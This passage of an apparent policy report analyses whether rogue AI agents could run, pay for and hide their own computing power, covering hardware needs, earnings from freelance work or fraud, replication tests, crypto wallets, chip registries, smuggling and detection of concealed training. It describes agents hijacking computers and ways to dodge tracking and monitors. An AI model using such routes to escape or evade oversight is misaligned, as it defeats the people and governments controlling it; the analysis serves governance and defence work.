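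These results don't contradict the four-month estimate, because scores on very long tasks have risen so steeply between generations that a model can be far behind in points but only months behind in time. The last column is probably the most relevant to an agent that must look after itself, and the best open model fails about four times in five on that measure. Hacking ability would also matter if the agent meant to steal its computing power. On a test called ExploitGym, K3.1 Pro scores 20.7 and GPT-6 Astra scores 42.4, according to IT之家's table.

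### Why the footprint shrinks

The figures above already include most of the memory savings possible from compression, because Moonshot trained K3 with 4-bit rounding in mind. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 divides the memory by four. Going down to 2 bits would at best halve the memory again, and the loss of quality would probably be greater.

Distillation, in which developers train a model to reproduce the results of one that needs more computing power, could reduce computing needs further. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. It repeatedly used a long search to find better moves than its network would have picked alone, then trained the network to pick those moves immediately. The finished program had a rating of 5,185 with search. Without search its rating was 3,055, about the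 level of a professional player, so the network had learned much, but not all, of what the search could do. Ord thinks it is unclear whether repeating this cycle would work as well for language models.

Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. That range is very wide and applies to training, but it can be roughly converted to model size. Under the usual scaling rules, a model's ideal size grows with the square root of its training compute, so the size needed for a given ability would shrink by a factor of 1.7 to 7.7 a year. K3's file is about 74 times as large as the Qwen file that fits on one card, so a model as good as K3 would fit on the card in about two years at the fast rate, or eight at the slow one.

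The conversion is crude, and it holds ability fixed, while developers keep trying to raise it. Mint reports that Amazon estimates Ergo is 19.6 times as compute-efficient as Kimi K2 Base, at least on computer code. Both models have about a trillion parameters, so the gains went into making a better model rather than a smaller one. Moonshot went from a trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion. Running the best open-weight model now takes more hardware than it used to, even though running a model of any given ability takes less.

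Which of these matters more depends on what an agent must be able to do. If an agent can survive unaided with some fixed level of skill, the hardware it needs will keep getting cheaper. If it has to compete with defenders who use the latest models, it will need something close to the latest hardware.

### Longer computation and larger populations

Another trend raises the compute an agent needs. Many recent models give better answers when they compute for longer on each task, usually by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Ord cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference compute can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in training compute, although the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

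Ord points out that if a future agent needed a hundred times as much computation per task, a given stock of chips could run only 1 per cent as many copies. Stolen or published weights would be worth less, because whoever had them would still have to pay to run the model. He expects both the benefits and the harms of open-weight models to become somewhat less important.

For a single agent, however, the extra computation mostly means extra time. The weights take up the same memory no matter how long the model reasons, though the growing text needs some additional working memory. Ord notes that the change can be seen as slowing the system down rather than reducing the number of copies. A task that takes K3.1 Pro 21.7 minutes would take about 36 hours and cost $158. That would be ruinous for a business with many customers, but an agent with no deadline might manage well. Ord also warns that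 longer computation could make misuse easier for someone who needs only a few difficult tasks done, because weaker models would be good enough.

Running the 1,200 or so agents of the July incident on Kimi K3 would take 120 clusters, or 3,840 H100s, at ten agents to a cluster as in the example above. The chips would cost about $7,700 an hour and draw nearly 5 megawatts. Newer chips and better software would reduce this considerably, since the arithmetic alone would in theory need only about thirty H100s. But if each task needed a hundred times the computation and the agents had to work just as fast, the original estimate would rise to 384,000 H100s, too many to hide in a small factory.

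Barnett suggests that if a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of extra inference, it may be feasible to run it that way only on large clusters, which his plan would already monitor. Monitoring those clusters would help against a fast-moving swarm, or against any agent that had to solve hard problems quickly. It would help much less against one slow agent on eight B300 GPUs, and not at all against a weaker agent on a gaming graphics card.

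## Whether an agent could obtain and pay for its own computing power

An agent running on a gaming card uses about $50 of electricity a month, and one with 32 rented H100s to itself costs about $46,000 a month. A person or a company now pays those bills. An agent without a sponsor would have to earn the money, or steal either the money or the computing power.

### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues write the requirement as an inequality. An agent can fund itself over some period, such as a week, if

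$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}.$$

The left side is expected revenue, the amount the agent would earn on average. The costs on the right are, in order, inference, outside tools and services, rented servers and storage, payment fees, and the work wasted on failed attempts.

The cost of failure depends on how good the agent is at its job. Suppose it spends $c$ on each attempt, clients accept a share $p$ of its work, and they pay $V$ for each job they accept and nothing for the rest. It then needs $1/p$ attempts, on average, for each payment, and it breaks even if

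$$pV \geq c.$$

An agent needs no fixed level of skill to pay for its own computing power. One that is very cheap to run can survive with a very low success rate, while an expensive one needs to succeed often or find well-paid work.

### How much freelance work agents can complete

The best evidence on $p$ comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test that Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built from real freelance projects. Its 240 projects come from the online marketplace Upwork and include architecture, video, audio and data analysis (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). The freelancers took 28.9 hours per project on average, and the median price was $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it.

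In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In the latest ranking, of 10 November, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, compared with 21.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The Center for AI Safety, which helped to create the index, says the top score doubles every three months. The scores so far fit that rate, but it can't continue for much longer because two more doublings would take the top score past 100 per cent.

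Some of the rise comes from more generous test conditions. The original tests capped an agent's spending at $30 per project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticised the work until it had no further objections or the money ran out. These changes matter less here than they would in a comparison between models, because an agent trying to cover its own costs could use the same arrangement if it could afford it.

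An agent might also misjudge whether its work would be accepted. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge in place of human evaluators, it accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, while people had accepted 6.25 per cent. One project included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, which GPT-5.5 had made with an image generator because its 3D model was crude and malformed. An agent that relied on a similar judge would take on jobs at a loss without realising it.

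### A worked example

The 240 projects were worth $143,991 in total, an average of $600 each. A few expensive projects raised the average to three times the median, so it makes sense to try both prices.

The cost of an attempt is harder to estimate. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes (thezvi, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). On a general benchmark, it averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). Freelance projects probably take more work than these tasks. This report uses July's spending limits of $50 and $150 as low and high guesses. $150 would pay for Fable 5.2 to read 10 million tokens and write 1.75 million.

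This is the agent's average profit or loss on each attempt, before hosting and payment fees:

| Share of projects completed | $600 job, $50 cost | $600 job, $150 cost | $200 job, $50 cost | $200 job, $150 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (best, October 2025) | −$35 | −$135 | −$45 | −$145 |
| 15.8% (best, July 2026) | +$45 | −$55 | −$18 | −$118 |
| 21.3% (second best, November 2026) | +$78 | −$22 | −$7 | −$107 |
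| 41.3% (best, November 2026) | +$198 | +$98 | +$33 | −$67 |

A year ago the agent would have lost money in all four columns. It now makes money in three, although at the higher cost it would have to complete 75 per cent of $200 jobs to break even. An agent could improve its results by choosing long, well-paid jobs. It wouldn't necessarily fail more often, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates don't fall as projects take people longer.

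Even a profitable agent can run out of money. If each attempt independently has a 41.3 per cent chance of success, an agent that starts with $750 and spends $150 on each attempt has about a 7 per cent chance of failing five times in a row and running out of money before its first payment. Qu and colleagues therefore expect such agents to keep reserves.

The most profitable agent in the table also depends on Anthropic, which supplies Fable 5.2 only as a closed model. An agent with its own copy of an open-weight model would avoid this dependence, and the best open models may be good enough. In Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a test of 122 professional tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 43.4 per cent, while the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9 per cent. But those tasks are public, and on Amazon's private tasks K3.1 Pro was much further behind the leading closed models. K3.1 Pro also needs a cluster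 of chips, and the agent would have to find enough paying work to keep the cluster busy or share it with others.

At the other extreme, an agent running on a gaming card could cover four months of electricity with one accepted job at $200. Even a success rate of a few per cent might be enough if it could attempt enough jobs. Nobody knows whether it would reach that rate, because Scale Labs' July table includes no model that small. The agent would also depend on someone who owns the card and leaves it switched on.

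### From finished work to income

The index excludes projects that involve direct contact with clients, so the agents never have to find a customer, agree a price, deal with complaints or collect the money. Those might well be the hardest parts of freelancing for a newcomer with no reviews and no legal identity.

The models did worse on other tests of real work. Epoch AI gave them tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models met an average of 65 per cent of the marking criteria. A client may pay nothing for work that is only 65 per cent right. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in a later round, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

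A few reports describe actual earnings. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They don't give its costs, and they complain that tests rarely measure revenue and costs together. They also mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. Running such a model all week would have cost the blogging agent about $168, leaving it about $32.

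One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a more ambitious attempt, in which the writer told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, then wrote a marketing plan and proposed prices. The work is impressive, but the newsletter still needed buyers.

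Competition may be a bigger obstacle than skill. The prices in the worked example are what clients paid human freelancers. A client who can rent Fable 5.2 directly has little reason to pay an anonymous agent $200 for the same work, and as more clients realise this, prices should fall towards the cost of running the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology did. Cheaper inference reduces costs for the agent's rivals as well as for the agent.

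A self-sovereign agent has one advantage because it has no owner to pay and only needs to cover its costs. But a legitimate company running the same model can also operate on thin margins, and it has a bank account, a reputation and the right to sue a customer who doesn't pay. The table therefore probably overstates what an unsponsored agent could keep earning from honest work.

### METR's analysis of 2024

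Rogue agents that turned to crime would not have to compete with law-abiding companies. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) estimated that 5 per cent of the market for one common type of email fraud would bring them hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At the rental price used earlier, $2 an hour for each H100, $200 million would pay for about 11,000 H100s for a year, enough to run some 3,500 Kimi K3 agents at ten agents to a cluster.

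METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication by rogue AI agents. It wasn't convinced that the threat was important, though, because the scenario required many things to happen and the agents might struggle to compete with law-abiding AI. Its staff disagreed about how much weight to give the threat. METR gave it lower priority and focused more on measuring whether AI could automate AI research.

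The estimate of income was the weakest part because it assumed, without evidence, that agents could win a share of an existing criminal market. Human criminals would also be using AI, and banks and police would respond to a sudden rise in fraud. But a small population of agents would need far less than a 5 per cent share. By the same arithmetic, ten agents sharing one cluster would need about $560,000 a year.

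Agents have become much more capable since 2024, so a lack of basic skill is now a poor reason to dismiss the threat. METR's point about competition has, if anything, become stronger. Stewart reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Most would presumably have paying owners, and some would work for banks and the police.

An agent might also get computing power without paying by breaking into other people's computers, as the agents in the July incident did until Hugging Face locked them out. This works only until the owner notices, and the owner may well notice an agent that needs 32 H100s, because they would add about $64 an hour to the bill.

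### Tests of replication

Obtaining computing power also takes practical skills, which Britain's AI Security Institute has tested separately. Its test, RepliBench, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, has 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover four parts of replication, which are obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of the system that stores them, starting a new copy on other computers, and keeping that copy running for a long time. In 2025 the researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat, though the models had many of the necessary skills and were improving rapidly. For example, the models could rent cloud servers but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

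The Institute later reported that success rates on such tasks had risen from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025. These were simplified tasks in controlled settings, and the Institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

An average success rate across separate tasks can make replication look easier than it is, because a real agent has to get through every stage in turn. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. In ten attempts, it would have a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but only if the failures cost little and alerted nobody. Both conditions hold in a laboratory, but elsewhere a failed attempt might use up the agent's money or lead a company to close its account.

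The tests may also overstate the difficulty for an agent that rents its model. Such an agent can skip copying weights and restart elsewhere with just its memory, instructions and keys, which take up very little space.

RepliBench measures whether models can do what researchers tell them to do, so a high score isn't evidence that a model would try to replicate unprompted. That is somewhat reassuring about accidents, but not about deliberate release, because the people who say they want to release an agent would presumably give it the same instructions.

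### Agents with their own money

An agent can't easily open a bank account, because banks want to know who their customers are. It can instead hold cryptocurrency, which belongs to whoever has the right cryptographic key. Qu and colleagues regard this as essential to self-sovereignty, because nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet through the currency's own rules. But Hu and Fangting (2026) point out in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that some digital coins have issuers that can freeze them.

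The best-known experiment with agents of this kind is Spore.fun, which began in 2024. Hu and Fangting describe language-model agents that held their own wallets and social-media accounts, issued digital tokens to pay their running costs and bred successors. Market performance determined which lines survived. Some agents exploited quirks of the platform, and descendants developed different behaviors.

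Spore.fun shows that software can hold money, spend it on its own operation and pass on some of its characteristics. It is weaker evidence that agents can earn enough to cover their running costs. People who buy a token issued by an AI may be buying it for the novelty, or betting that its price will rise. Such demand can disappear suddenly, and it seems unlikely to support thousands of agents.

Agents can also spend money sensibly, at least when someone else provides it. In a test called FrontierML, researchers gave agents $10, $50 or $200 and 12 hours to build a machine-learning system for a particular job. The agents had to decide what data and computing power to buy. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 481* that across 21 such tasks, stronger agents reliably turned a larger budget into better results. These agents could already handle the spending half of the break-even condition, but they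 didn't have to earn anything.

Some sellers of computing power don't require the identity checks that gave trouble in RepliBench. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) reports that anyone can already buy computation on some networks without an account, and that some services sell the use of open-weight models for cryptocurrency on the same terms. An agent can therefore buy its own inference today. The paper is a work of speculative design about agents that carry out the wishes of the dead, but it presents this part as fact, and Qu and colleagues likewise describe a growing number of services that accept such payments. Neither paper measures how much computing power is sold this way. There may be plenty for an agent that needs one small server but not enough for a population that needs thousands of H100s.

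Hu and Fangting point out that running out of money doesn't permanently shut these agents down. An agent stops when it can't pay for its next transaction, but its wallet and instructions can remain on the network, and anyone who sends it money later can restart it. An agent that fails the break-even condition might therefore survive on donations, or lie dormant until prices fall far enough for it to cover its costs. Someone would have to be willing to send the money, and its old suppliers would have to still be in business.

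Hu and Long describe the Spore.fun agents as running with no human able to stop them. They are referring to trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The seal protects the agent's keys and stops the owner from changing its instructions, but the owner can still switch the machine off. The agent would then survive only if it had a copy elsewhere, or enough money to pay for someone to start one.

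## Whether the world's AI chips can be found and tracked

An agent that can pay for its computing power still runs on a machine somebody owns, and a government that wants to shut the agent down has to find that machine. The surest way is to track chips from the factory, because they spread among more owners at each later step.

### From the factory to the data centre

The most advanced chips are made with ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. ASML sells only a few dozen of its most advanced machines a year and sends its own staff to maintain them, so it has a good idea where they are. TSMC and a few other companies use them to make processors. Other suppliers make high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside a processor. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory into a finished chip.

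| Stage | What a regulator can count | Who has the records |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines | ASML, for the most advanced kind |
| Fabrication | Wafers | TSMC and a few others |
| Memory | Stacks of high-bandwidth memory | A handful of suppliers |
| Packaging | Finished chips | A few companies |
| Sale | Servers and their buyers | Assemblers, distributors and resellers in many countries |
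| Installation | Chips in use | Every owner of a data centre |

A regulator can check the early counts against each other. Each H100 has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory, so a factory that secretly made 100,000 extra H100s would need eight million gigabytes of memory that some supplier had left out of its records.

Chips are harder to count after packaging. Chip companies may deliver them to firms that assemble servers rather than to the company that will use them, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that installation can take months more. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that some of its chips had been smuggled into China. He said the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

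### How many chips there are, and who owns them

Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, put the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. According to Epoch's figures, relayed in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), capacity has been doubling every seven months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of six to eight. At that rate, the total would have reached about 40 million by December. The calculations below use the May figure because it doesn't depend on extrapolation.

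These totals are approximate. Most sales estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have confidence intervals whose upper end is about twice the lower end, and Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips or track smaller manufacturers. It converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing peak arithmetic speed, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The number of agents a chip can run usually depends on its memory, so converting H100-equivalents to a number of agents is even less precise.

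Ownership is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The companies that train the leading models often rent from them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.2 million, and that both owned very little of the hardware.

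A regulator could therefore reach most of the world's AI computing power through five American companies. But if the 71 per cent share still held in May, the other owners together had 5.8 million H100-equivalents. They include Chinese companies, smaller cloud companies and a large group that Epoch labels "Other".

Nobody has published a good breakdown of AI chips by country. Epoch records who owns chips, which doesn't show where they are, because American companies often build data centres abroad. Its "China" category covers chips sold to companies based in China. Most of those chips are probably in the country, but the category leaves out smuggled ones. China also makes its own chips. According to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 3 per cent of the total for the five manufacturers it lists.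 No American export rule or Nvidia software would track those chips, so a complete count needs China's help.

### New chips and old ones

Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. If every manufacturer began registering its new chips today, and the world's computing power kept growing at its present rate, registered chips would provide three quarters of that power in 14 months and 94 per cent in 28 months.

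That would be very good coverage for preventing huge training runs. It's less useful against agents, because the unregistered chips, equivalent to twenty million or more H100s, would remain in use until they wore out, and AI chips generally last several years. Barnett notes that smuggled chips are the worst of these because they may lack the formal records investigators would need to trace them.

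Governments could also search for the buildings that house AI chips. The chips use a lot of power and give off heat, which infrared cameras can detect from a distance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of BLOOM, an early open model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. The 32 H100s that can run Kimi K3 would use only about 960 kilowatt-hours a day. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

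Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend relying mainly on chip tracking, partly because secret data centres may be hard to detect. They propose first locating each chip, by inspection or at the factory, and then monitoring it continuously.

### Registries and customer checks

A chip registry would work much like a car registry. The manufacturer would record each chip's identity and first buyer, every later owner would report a sale or move, and inspectors would visit to check whether the chips are at their registered locations.

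Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample, but the sample must be larger when fewer chips are missing. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 registered chips and its owner has secretly sold 1,000. An inspector who asks to see 30 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If the owner has sold only 32, enough for one copy of Kimi K3, checking 300 chips gives a 62 per cent chance, and the inspector must check about 900 to reach 95 per cent.

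Cloud companies know who is renting a chip, which the register of owners doesn't show. To bill customers, they already record the type and number of chips each one uses, and for how long. Ansari rates monitoring through these records as possible now. "Know your customer" checks, which banks already carry out, would add the customer's identity, real owners and stated purpose. A company could also add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total nears a limit, without looking at the customer's data.

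A customer can get around a limit by splitting the work among several companies, but an agent could probably stay under the limit without doing so. The 2023 US order, since revoked, covered only clusters that could perform more than $10^{20}$ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. The threshold in the November 2026 rule is much lower, but many copies of Kimi K3 could still run without reaching it.

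Identity checks on every customer, however small, would be more of an obstacle. An agent has no passport or registered company, so it would need a human accomplice, stolen documents or a seller that doesn't check identity, as some already don't. Stopping those sellers would mean regulating the smallest rental companies as strictly as the largest, in every country where they might set up. Checks on cloud customers also wouldn't cover people who own their chips.

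### How location verification works

Location verification could replace some of the inspectors' visits. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A basic version has three steps:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
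3. The server checks the signature and stops the clock.

If the round trip took time $t$, the signal travelled there and back within it, so the distance $d$ between server and chip satisfies

$$d \leq \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because even a perfect connection would take more than 17 milliseconds. It could be in Malaysia or Indonesia, though, and several servers in different places would be needed to narrow that down.

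Delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. They occur because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. An honest owner with a bad connection might therefore fail the test, but a cheat can't pass it just by routing the signal through another country. The random number prevents the cheat from preparing replies in advance and storing them on a nearby computer.

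The weak point is the key, because Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. A cheap computer in Singapore could then sign on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen, and the delay would match a chip in Singapore. Preventing this requires chips that are hard to open, or at least, as Ansari recommends, chips that show whether they have been opened. Inspectors would still have to examine some of them.

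An owner can also disconnect the chip. An inspector would know from the silence that something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone. A company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia has good reason to keep its chips connected, but someone with enough chips to run one agent may never need to buy another.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

In the most careful public estimate, written for CNAS in 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence comes from court cases, resellers' advertisements and journalists' interviews, and successful smugglers try to avoid leaving such evidence.

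Other figures fall within that range but don't narrow it much. Reports have identified at least eight smuggling networks with deals worth over $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Together that is at least $800 million, which would buy about 20,000 chips at roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server. Nvidia called the diversion that authorities and the media had found "insignificant" beside the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but it may be right about China's total capacity.

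In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling. The US Department of Justice said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that misstated the goods and their destination. Larger cases have not been proved. In March 2026 the department charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars to China (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes the charges).

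Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in the summer of 2025 after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. In December 2026, while the Justice Department was investigating, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company had still found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips. The blocked inspections were reason enough to stop further sales, but they didn't establish where the chips already sold were.

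### Export controls and tracking in December 2026

American policy on selling chips to China changed direction twice in 2026. In January, the government stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips and began deciding case by case (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). By December, Nvidia had stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip it was allowed to sell there.

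November's remote-access rule also tightened controls on other countries. Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, except those going to American companies, which must report monthly instead. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use if a data centre won't provide information about its customers. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to a restricted customer.

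That last power may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. Nvidia now says it supports such a law too.

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, says that inspections or sworn statements could meet this requirement, as could signals from the chip, and that the Act would provide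 no means of disabling a diverted chip. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, plans a stricter one next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online.

The chip industry's trade association had called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course comply, but never put this in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tool, Fleet Intelligence.

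Each of Nvidia's data-centre chips leaves the factory with a digital certificate. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with that certificate and sends them to Nvidia, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips. If each counted as one H100, that would be about half a per cent of the world stock in May, although newer chips would count for more. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

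All these measures aim to keep large quantities of computing power from China. They could give governments the records and tools for a wider system, but they aren't designed to find a few dozen chips in, say, Ohio.

### How many agents the untracked chips could run

Hyperstack's set-up for Kimi K3 used 32 H100s, which might serve about ten agents at once. On that basis, these are the numbers of agents that various untracked stocks could support:

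| Untracked H100-equivalents | Clusters of 32 | Agents, at ten per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (low estimate of smuggling in 2024) | 312 | 3,120 |
| 20,000 (0.1% of the May 2026 stock) | 625 | 6,250 |
| 140,000 (median estimate of smuggling in 2024) | 4,375 | 43,750 |
| 200,000 (1% of the stock) | 6,250 | 62,500 |
| 1,000,000 (5% of the stock) | 31,250 | 312,500 |

Even a system that tracked 99.999 per cent of the stock would miss 200 H100-equivalents, enough to build six clusters and run about sixty agents. No register is that accurate. Judging by chips alone, the argument's second premise, that no global control will be complete, seems true.

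The table gives upper limits, however, and probably very generous ones. An agent needs a machine that the government can't find and an owner who tolerates the agent or doesn't notice it. Most untracked chips have owners who bought them for some other purpose. A Chinese company that paid smugglers for a server wants to run its own models on it and would presumably delete a stray agent that it noticed. Chips scattered in ones and twos also can't easily run a model as large as K3.

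Tracking could still greatly reduce the number of agents. If 99 per cent of chips were under effective control, the remainder could run only a hundredth as many agents as the whole stock. Scarcity would also raise the rent for untracked chips. At twice the usual rent, an agent using 32 untracked H100s would need $128 an hour instead of $64, and many agents that could otherwise cover their costs would be unable to. This supports limiting chips to reduce the number of agents, but it doesn't help if the number must be zero.

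### Gaming cards and personal computers

These totals exclude gaming cards because Epoch counts only dedicated AI chips. But a gaming card can run a small open-weight model. If two million people had suitable cards and one in a thousand let an agent run on theirs, 2,000 agents would be running on machines that no AI chip registry listed.

Ordinary computers with a lot of memory make it even harder to separate AI hardware from other hardware. In 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer, the Mac Studio, with up to 512 GB of memory that its graphics processor could use. Four with the maximum memory could hold Kimi K3's 1,561 GB file, though they would run the model far more slowly than a cluster of H100s.

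Scher and Thiergart expect that governments would define certain products as "AI chips" and exclude the rest, as American export controls already do. This is the only practical way to run a registry, since the alternative is to register a large share of the world's computers, but weaker agents could still run on unregistered hardware.

### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China has already tried to stop people using one kind of computer. In May 2021 its government called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining, in which machines compete to solve numerical puzzles and the winners receive new coins. Provincial authorities closed mining sites over the following weeks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated China's share of the world's mining at 46 per cent in April, zero in July and August, 22 per cent in September, and 21 per cent in January 2022.

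The figure of zero was almost certainly wrong, since nobody could have rebuilt a fifth of the world's mining in a month. The Cambridge researchers located miners by the internet addresses they used to connect to mining pools, which share out work and rewards. They suspected that many Chinese miners had hidden behind foreign addresses at first and later stopped doing so. By January the worldwide total had recovered to about its level before the ban, so mining in China had fallen by roughly half. In November 2025 Reuters reported an industry estimate that China still had about 14 per cent of the world's mining.

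The Chinese government controls the country's electricity grid and could close large mining sites quickly, but much of the mining continued or resumed. This suggests that finding every AI chip would be difficult too. Mining machines are also easier to identify in one respect, because they have no other use, while a rack of H100s could be doing many different kinds of work.

Still, Bitcoin miners had advantages that AI agents would lack. Bitcoin pays out a nearly fixed number of coins a day however many machines compete, so when China's large sites closed, every machine still running earned more. Agents would not automatically earn more when a government shut down others. Miners could also legally move their machines to the United States or Kazakhstan. A worldwide control on AI chips would prevent such moves if every country took part. And a single mining machine can run in a shed, whereas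 the best open-weight models need a cluster of expensive chips that only a few manufacturers make.

An AI agent running on a gaming card is harder to detect than a cryptocurrency miner. The card uses about 450 watts, compared with around 3,000 for a typical mining machine of the time, and the agent never has to connect to a mining pool, where researchers could count it.

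## Whether anyone can check what the chips are running

A government may know where a rack of AI chips is and who owns it, but not whether the chips are training a model, running one or doing something else, such as forecasting the weather. Checking this is called workload verification. To stop dangerous agents this way, a monitor would have to recognise that a chip is running a model, identify the model, and then judge what it is doing. Most research so far addresses the simpler question of whether the chips are training a model or running one.

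### Telling training from inference

During training, a data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. In each step, the chips all calculate at once, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange their results, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that one cycle lasts about a second. Inference has no such cycle, because requests arrive at random and the server keeps adding and dropping them.

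Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote software that follows this beat as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, it needed five minutes of readings to catch at least 96 per cent of unhidden training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. They then tried eight ways of hiding a run. The best one evaded detection in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small training experiments, hiding a run took roughly two to four times as much compute to get the same result.

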